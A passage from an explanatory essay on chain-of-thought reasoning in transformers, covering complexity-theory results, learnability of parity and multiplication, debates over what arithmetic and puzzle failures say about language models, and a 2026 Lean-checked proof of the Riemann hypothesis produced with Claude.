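With written steps, each pass can start from the result of the previous one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues say the network's "effective depth" therefore grows with the length of the chain of thought. They proved that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write out a complete step-by-step evaluation of arithmetic expressions of any length, and that four layers are enough for systems of linear equations. Both tasks use remainders after division by a prime number, so every number fits into one token. They also proved that transformers can write out the solutions to a broad class of dynamic programming problems.

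Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps it may write before answering:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | only problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| about n | at least all that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| any fixed power of n | exactly those that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

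A logarithmic number of steps adds little computational power, and they know of no concrete problem for which it would help. A linear number is enough for the game with five cups, since the model can write down the new arrangement after every move. The constructions used for the last two rows assume an idealized form of attention and slight changes to the standard architecture.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result for networks with constant precision. With T written steps, such a network can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained transformers on tasks that probably require sequential work, including rearrangements like those of the cups. Models that wrote steps succeeded with few layers, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed.

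These theorems contradict the 2023 claim that writing token by token is a fundamental obstacle, if that claim is about expressive power. Writing token by token lets a transformer go beyond its fixed number of sequential steps. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² one-digit products, well within the polynomial range. So when GPT-3 failed on longer problems after training on scratchpads, the cause was most likely what it had learned or how reliably it applied it.

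### How many steps a task requires

The theorems above show that a certain number of steps is enough. Determining whether a model could use fewer is harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have proved few lower bounds on the number of steps. The most relevant are in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a simplified model where each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many.

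Parity is the question of whether a string of N bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. A model can solve it by writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Amiri and colleagues proved that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to N, so no method is substantially shorter.

The proof fixes some of the input bits to values that make the attention heads attend to them, so that every activation depends on only a small number of the remaining bits. If the chain of thought is short, fixing a few more bits determines all of its tokens and the answer, while many input bits are still free. But parity depends on every bit, so a short chain cannot compute it.

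Computing the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers also requires a number of steps at least proportional to N. The school method takes about N² steps, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about N log N. Position signals that line up the digits help a lot with addition, but they cannot remove this lower bound for multiplication. Addition needs no written steps in the simplified model.

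The lower bound and the proof that transformers can multiply without written steps assume different kinds of attention, so they do not conflict. Real transformers can average over many positions, as the multiplication construction requires, so the lower bound does not strictly apply to them. Amiri and colleagues defend their model by noting that heads in trained language models often concentrate on a few positions. They leave open whether any realistic model allows much shorter chains that training can also find. Such results are hard to extend. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) ties the power of a single hard-attention layer to an older measure of a function's complexity, and describes the step to more layers or ordinary attention as a challenge for future work.

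If the bound approximates real networks, implicit chain of thought should have difficulty with long numbers. GPT-2 Small needed written steps for eleven-digit numbers, which is consistent with this prediction, but the cause could also be that the network was too small or wasn't trained for long enough.

*Ceiling of a Task* examines what the content of a chain contributes in ordinary transformers. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is still a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the best that any shallow circuit achieves on the task. A chain that raises accuracy above this ceiling must contain tokens that build on one another over a growing number of steps. In experiments with tasks like the cup game, small transformers were always right with their chain and fell to chance when the researchers erased it. The steps do not have to be readable or describe the method accurately,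 so the result is compatible with other researchers' findings of invalid but useful steps.

### Solutions that training does not find

Parity and multiplication both lie within TC0, yet transformers have trouble learning them without written steps. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, which for parity is all of them. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin had earlier shown that a transformer can represent a function this sensitive on long inputs only with parameters so finely tuned that a tiny change ruins the result. Training rarely finds such parameters. Written steps avoid the problem because each step depends on only a few tokens.

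In multiplication, the middle digits of the product are the most sensitive. When Amiri and colleagues trained a transformer on twelve-digit products, it predicted the digits at both ends perfectly but did much worse in the middle. Small two-layer models that wrote out the Fourier-based steps succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits. This line of theory fits the 2023 results far better than the bounds on composition do, because it covers multiplication itself and correctly predicts which digits are hard. The relative information gain of the digits and the local optimum that stalled a small network's training also correctly predict which digits are hard.

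Another obstacle is finding which inputs matter. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten particular bits out of a hundred, and the model does not know which ten. There are about 17 trillion possible choices, and a guess that includes nine of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance. Amiri and colleagues cite several proofs that supervised intermediate steps make such hidden parities easier to learn, since the model can then find the bits a few at a time. They caution that these proofs do not cover the parity of the whole input, where every bit counts and there are none to pick out. Multiplication seems to combine both difficulties, because a network has to find the digit pairs for each column and the result is sensitive to nearly all of them.

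*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) offers a proof that training on written steps can also lead to success on longer problems. Feng, Zhang and colleagues observed this in experiments on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming problems. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on written steps learned all four tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training. Scratchpad training can therefore help models solve longer problems, at least for some tasks and formats, although it failed to do so in GPT-3.

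In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples a model needs to learn a composed task. They trained LLaMA models from scratch on four tasks, including multiplication and the dynamic programming problem from the 2023 study, and on the simpler tasks that make up each one. For multiplication, the simpler tasks were addition and multiplying by a single digit.

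In one of the study's own tasks, the model gets a list of words in which the last two characters of one word are the first two of another. It has to follow these links from word to word and write down the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits. A model with 150 million parameters needed about a million examples to learn this, roughly ten times as many as for all the component tasks together. All four composed tasks took more examples than their components combined, and training on the components at the same time hardly helped. The models apparently learned each composed task from scratch instead of reusing what they had already learned.

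Intermediate targets made learning easier here too. A model with only 28 million parameters learned the word task from 300,000 examples when extra outputs inside the network were trained to predict intermediate results. The larger model scored zero after training on the same number of examples without these targets.

Thomm and colleagues also prove that networks that memorize their training data can need vastly more examples than an ideal learner. The proof relies on artificial datasets that hide a hard problem in the training examples and its solution in the test answers, so it has little bearing on arithmetic. Their experiments are more relevant, but they measure how much data a model needs to master problems like those in training. GPT-3 had enough data to master such problems but failed on larger ones. Later models also did better on the word task. GPT-4 never solved it with any of the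 chain-of-thought prompts tried, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 70% when given a description of the method.

### The theory applied to the three tasks

The dynamic programming task turns out to need very little sequential work. Let dᵢ be the difference between neighbouring stored sums, dpᵢ − dpᵢ₊₁. The recursion then becomes

`d_i = max(0, a_i − d_{i+1})`

The numbers in the list run from −5 to 5, so this difference is always a whole number from 0 to 5. A machine with six states can therefore compute all the differences by reading the list backwards, and a linear number of written steps is enough for a transformer to do the same. In the worked example [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the differences from right to left are 2, 3, 0, 2 and 1.

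A random list usually requires even less. The best selection never includes a negative number, so each one splits the list into parts that a solver can handle separately. A random list of ten has four or five negative numbers on average, which leaves only short runs between them. Theorems about long chains of dependent lookups do not explain why models failed on lists like these.

Complexity theory is most informative about the logic grid puzzles. The general problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, transformers cannot solve all large puzzles with a chain of thought of polynomial length. The 2023 paper's statement that transformers can express all its tasks is therefore safe only for puzzles up to a fixed size. The elimination method in its scratchpads may have to try exponentially many clue combinations. These limits do not explain why GPT-4 failed on puzzles that a short computer search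 can solve.

The way GPT-3 failed at multiplication is evidence against an architectural limit. Its accuracy collapsed just beyond the problem sizes in its training data, whereas a limit on expressive power would depend on the size of the network and the problem.

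## What the failures show about the capability of language models

Theory gives little reason to attribute GPT-3's failure at multiplication to the transformer architecture. People still disagree about what such failures imply for language models in general, and the views of the 2023 study's lead author have shifted.

### Collapsed composition

Dziri and colleagues' main worry is what they call "collapsed compositionality", in which a model skips the intermediate steps of a problem and goes straight from the question to an answer that resembles ones in its training data. A task that seems to need many steps may then need very few, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the model can combine steps. Dziri and colleagues concluded that overcoming or offsetting these limits requires "fundamental innovations".

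The best argument that GPT-3 had not learned the rule is that its accuracy collapsed just outside its training range. The accuracy of a solver that applied the rule with occasional errors would have declined gradually.

Dziri still held this view in January 2025, when she told Quanta Magazine that the fine-tuned model was "mimicking something that it has seen". By April 2026 she had modified it, according to Oren Bochman's notes on her keynote, *Towards Trustworthy LLMs* (2026). She still said that models fail at simple tasks such as large-number arithmetic without tools, although they solve Olympiad-style problems, and she blamed weak generalization beyond the training data. The 2023 paper had contrasted pattern matching with "general reasoning capabilities", but she now counted it as a form of reasoning, though not one strong enough for creativity or for problems far from the training data.

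Her own later research may explain part of the change. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, she and her co-authors turned Manufactoria, an old browser game about factories that sort robots, into a programming task with a newly invented language. A small Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, so rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers therefore began by giving credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy suddenly rose to near-perfect levels about 450 training steps after the switch.

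Nobody had shown the model a worked solution, so it can't have copied one. However, the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles. In another task, programming a simulation of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder and combined versions but kept failing when a problem needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

### Fuzzy matching and the training distribution

Gallagher drew the broader lesson from the 2023 paper that it is often more accurate to think of language models as search engines. On this view, they may ignore the steps given in the prompt and combine rough matches instead.

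Gallagher also raised two doubts about this reading. First, if fuzzy matching were a general limitation, it would be odd that changing how the network marks digit positions fixes addition but not multiplication. Later training methods that also got models to multiply strengthen this doubt. Second, much of the literature, including Gallagher's own article, says that models are not "systematic" or "algorithmic" without defining either word. The dispute is therefore hard to settle, because it is unclear what a model would have to do to count as systematic.

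Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, expects the failures to persist. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), on Apple's puzzle study, he repeats an argument he dates to 1998 that neural networks can generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. The programmer Simon Willison thought the Apple study got far more attention than it warranted. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus points out that even o1 got worse at multiplication as the numbers grew, while a calculator would stay at 100%. He also cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his team, who found that o1's accuracy was reasonable on small problems but fell quickly on larger ones. Kambhampati's group also ran the maze experiments in which models trained on steps from the wrong maze still found correct solutions. Kambhampati therefore doubts that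 written steps are evidence that a model is reasoning.

The argument from training data has held up well so far. Researchers have kept finding a problem size at which models fail, even as that size has grown. But the argument is hard to test on commercial models because their training data is unpublished, so a critic can always claim that the problems a model solved fell within the range of the data and the ones it failed fell outside it.

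Yejin Choi, the last-listed author of the 2023 paper, seems to accept Marcus's premise but not his pessimism. An automatically generated summary of what appears to be her January 2026 interview on The TWIML AI Podcast quotes her as saying, "Whatever is out of distribution, just make in distribution." If progress works this way, Marcus may be right about how the models generalize, but the limit on what they can do isn't fixed, because developers can move it with the effort of adding training data.

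Others attribute the failures mainly to training and format. Andrew Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that "basic interventions" such as better position signals might bring a lot of progress without a new architecture. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam and two co-authors, 2026) concludes that a model has weak procedural skills before reinforcement learning, which then builds them into reliable strategies. *From Atomic to Composite* finds that models trained only to imitate examples learn shortcuts that fail on new combinations, while reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

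This position is strong because a single transformer that succeeds refutes the claim that transformers can't. But a remedy for one task often does little for another, which weakens the position. In *OMEGA*, reinforcement learning on easy logic grid puzzles raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30% to 91% on puzzles of the same difficulty, and by 53 percentage points on harder ones. The same method barely helped the model find greatest common divisors. Its accuracy on the hardest of five levels stayed at 3%, even after training on the other four.

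### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which can suffer from fatigue, distraction or limited memory. Someone who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar. Similarly, a model might have the competence to multiply but fail because the test doesn't let it write out the intermediate steps.

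*OMEGA* describes a case in which a model could do the steps of a procedure but did less of the work as problems got harder. DeepSeek-R1 had to find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. The routine procedure for this takes longer for larger matrices. In the model's wrong answers, the share of the text spent on calculation fell from about 65% for the easiest problems to under 40% for the hardest, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. The calculations themselves became more accurate, so arithmetic slips were apparently not the main problem. The percentages are approximate because another model labelled the steps.

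Being able to do each step only partly excuses a model that regularly starts guessing when the work gets long. Recognizing when to keep calculating is part of knowing a procedure, and such a model lacks this ability, which a competent person has even when tired. The difference between failing to finish the steps and being unable to do them matters more for the remedy. Rewarding a model for finishing its calculations might fix the first fault, but a model that cannot do the steps has to learn them first.

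Almost any failure could be explained as one of performance rather than competence, so that explanation needs to be tested by removing the suspected obstacle. Written steps in the prompt removed most of GPT-4's errors on three-digit products, so much of the original failure at that size was one of performance. GPT-4 still failed on the largest products with these steps, so something else was missing there. GPT-3 had plenty of examples as well as written steps and still failed on longer numbers. For these two models, it is fairly sound to infer a lack of competence from failure on large products, but the inference doesn't extend to later models with different training.

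Tests that forbid code or written steps are legitimate if the conclusion keeps the same restriction. For example, errors on a multiplication test of this kind show that GPT-5.2 makes mistakes when it has to answer immediately, not that it can't multiply.

### The comparison with people

Dziri and colleagues compared GPT-4's 59% accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers with the performance of people who know the rules, but most people need paper to do this. When the prompt contains only the question and the model gives only the answer, the task is closer to mental arithmetic, which most people would also do badly. Prompts with written steps make a fairer comparison, and with these GPT-4 got 92% right, which may be close to what a pupil who makes careless mistakes would achieve.

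The difference shows on longer problems. A pupil who got one in a hundred one-digit products wrong but made no other mistakes would still multiply two five-digit numbers correctly 78% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy fell to about zero at that size, a much steeper drop than the extra work alone would explain.

Gallagher and Marcus both set a standard that most people couldn't meet. Gallagher says that a person who has learned multiplication can multiply large numbers as reliably as small ones, but the imaginary pupil can't. Marcus compares models with a calculator, which meets the standard without any reasoning. Perfect accuracy is a sensible requirement for a tool that does people's accounts, but a poor test of whether a solver follows a rule. A better test is whether accuracy falls no faster than expected from the number of steps, and whether the solver can find and correct its slips.

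Puzzles show a similar contrast. The original logic grid puzzle, which *Life International* printed in 1962, has five houses with five attributes each. A patient reader with a pencil could solve it, though not every reader would have. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 solved none of the puzzles of that size and 10% of those with four houses and four attributes.

Dziri does not object to shortcuts, which people use all the time, but she thinks people, unlike models, can tell when a shortcut is appropriate. R1's guesses about large matrices support this view. People also need far less practice than GPT-3, which was trained on 1.8 million multiplication examples. According to Bochman's record of her 2026 keynote, Dziri included efficiency in her definition of reasoning and called it an unsolved problem. High scores do not show that a model learns efficiently, because they don't measure how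 much training it needed to reach them.

A teacher can learn a lot about a pupil from a few multiplications because human skills tend to go together. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that AI, by contrast, can excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Testers therefore can't judge a model's wider ability from its arithmetic, whether the result is good or bad.

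### From three tasks to reasoning in general

Dziri and colleagues wrote of weaknesses in "certain intellectual tasks", but some accounts went further. Quanta Magazine described a possible "hard limit" and argued that position signals and chains of thought only let models do more sophisticated pattern matching. The pattern-matching claim is difficult to dispute because it is difficult to test. If a model that correctly writes out every step of a long multiplication is still matching patterns, then so is a pupil who does the same.

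In the same article, Binghui Peng, whose theorems set limits on what transformers can compose, says that larger models can solve harder problems but will fail on even larger ones. That is true of every solver with limited time and memory, so it doesn't distinguish transformers from people or ordinary computers.

The three tasks of 2023 are also scored without partial credit, so we can learn little from them about tasks such as summarizing a report, where one faulty step may not ruin the result.

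*OMEGA* found the same decline with problem size as the 2023 result, but in newer models and more kinds of mathematics. It tested four reasoning models from early 2025 on 40 types of problem from six areas, including geometry and combinatorics. The models did well on the easiest versions, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. At the highest level of one combinatorial problem, they found no correct answer in dozens of attempts, although a dynamic programming solution to an example needs only 36 intermediate values. A program generated these problems too, and each has a single exact answer, so the results don't show that the decline occurs in every kind of reasoning.

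### The advice of 2023 in hindsight

Dziri and colleagues suggested using transformers for tasks with only a few steps, or where an approximate answer is enough, such as the leading digit of a product. They also recommended adding planning modules and methods that let a model improve its answer over several rounds.

Developers largely went against the first suggestion and trained models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Some systems still follow it by splitting a long task into single moves and sending each one to the model separately, as in the Tower of Hanoi run with more than a million moves.

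The suggestion to prefer lenient tasks has held up least well. Exact tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Programming tasks are especially suitable because a model can earn partial credit for each test its program passes, as in the Manufactoria experiment. Some of the greatest progress has therefore come in mathematics and programming, where answers often have to be exactly right to be useful.

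The advice about revision was better. Reasoning models do revise their work, although mostly within a single chain of thought instead of through a separate module. Revision can also do harm. In *OMEGA*, which Dziri co-wrote, about 38% of R1's wrong answers to the easiest problems came after it had already found the right one. The paper concludes that self-correction is not enough to stop early mistakes from compounding. But the 38% figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often revision turned a wrong answer into a right one.

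Whether the progress since 2023 needed "fundamental innovations" depends on what counts as one. As far as developers have disclosed, reasoning models are still transformers that write one token at a time. The main changes are in how developers train them and how much the models write before answering. The 2023 paper now looks too strong in claiming that choosing one word after another "constrains their error recovery capability" and that written steps could not remove the obstacle.

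### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and errors in addition

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he produced with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

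A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

Claude had already produced a result in this area. Anthropic reports that when someone asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, it failed but found a different new result. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude to produce a version that Lean could check.

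In the same year, Google's researchers reported that leading models make errors when they add long numbers without code. The contrast with Alpöge and Claude's result is striking, but the models and conditions differed. The addition study used models from 2025 and told them to write only the answer. Alpöge and Claude worked for months and had a program to check the result.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general ability. He credits Alpöge's guidance, Lean and Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. He argues that medicine and business have nothing comparable because answers there are much harder to verify. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside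 chess.

The point about Lean is the strongest of these. Lean rejects faulty steps, so a model can fail many times before it finds a step that works. In the error-propagation argument, the checker raises the chance of recovery without making the model more accurate. A model that writes out a sum has no such help unless it runs code. A proof that depended on a checker therefore does not contradict the 2023 claim about unaided transformers.

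The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Engineers built Deep Blue to play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use for writing and programming. Alpöge also did not supply all the ideas. He said that he pointed out the direction and Claude proposed the key chain of steps, according to a Chinese-language report on the verification (Huxiu, 2026). Other results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes an article by Konstantin Kakaes that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

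Those who attribute the 2023 failures to training can also point out that a checker only accepts or rejects steps. Someone or something has to propose steps that fit together, and no training text contained this proof. The 2023 paper predicted that pattern matching would fail on "uncommon or complex examples", and this proof is very complex. A sceptic can reply that the pieces were familiar. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio recognises most of the field's last 50 years of work in the argument. But composition means combining known pieces into something new, and human mathematicians also build proofs from known results.

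None of this shows that Claude adds reliably. A search for a proof can succeed after many failed attempts if it turns up good ideas, but a single mistake in a long sum makes the answer wrong, even though adding requires no ideas. Anyone who can prove theorems in number theory can also add two 100-digit numbers on paper, given some patience. We can't assume the same of models, so their addition has to be tested separately.

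The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should give people insight and that this one has not. Alpöge has not published a version in ordinary mathematical language. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first put its length at over 250,000 pages, a figure that Marcus repeats, but later called that a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages. Every step of the proof is valid, but nobody can yet follow the whole. GPT-3 had almost the reverse problem, since it often reached correct products through steps that anyone could see were wrong.
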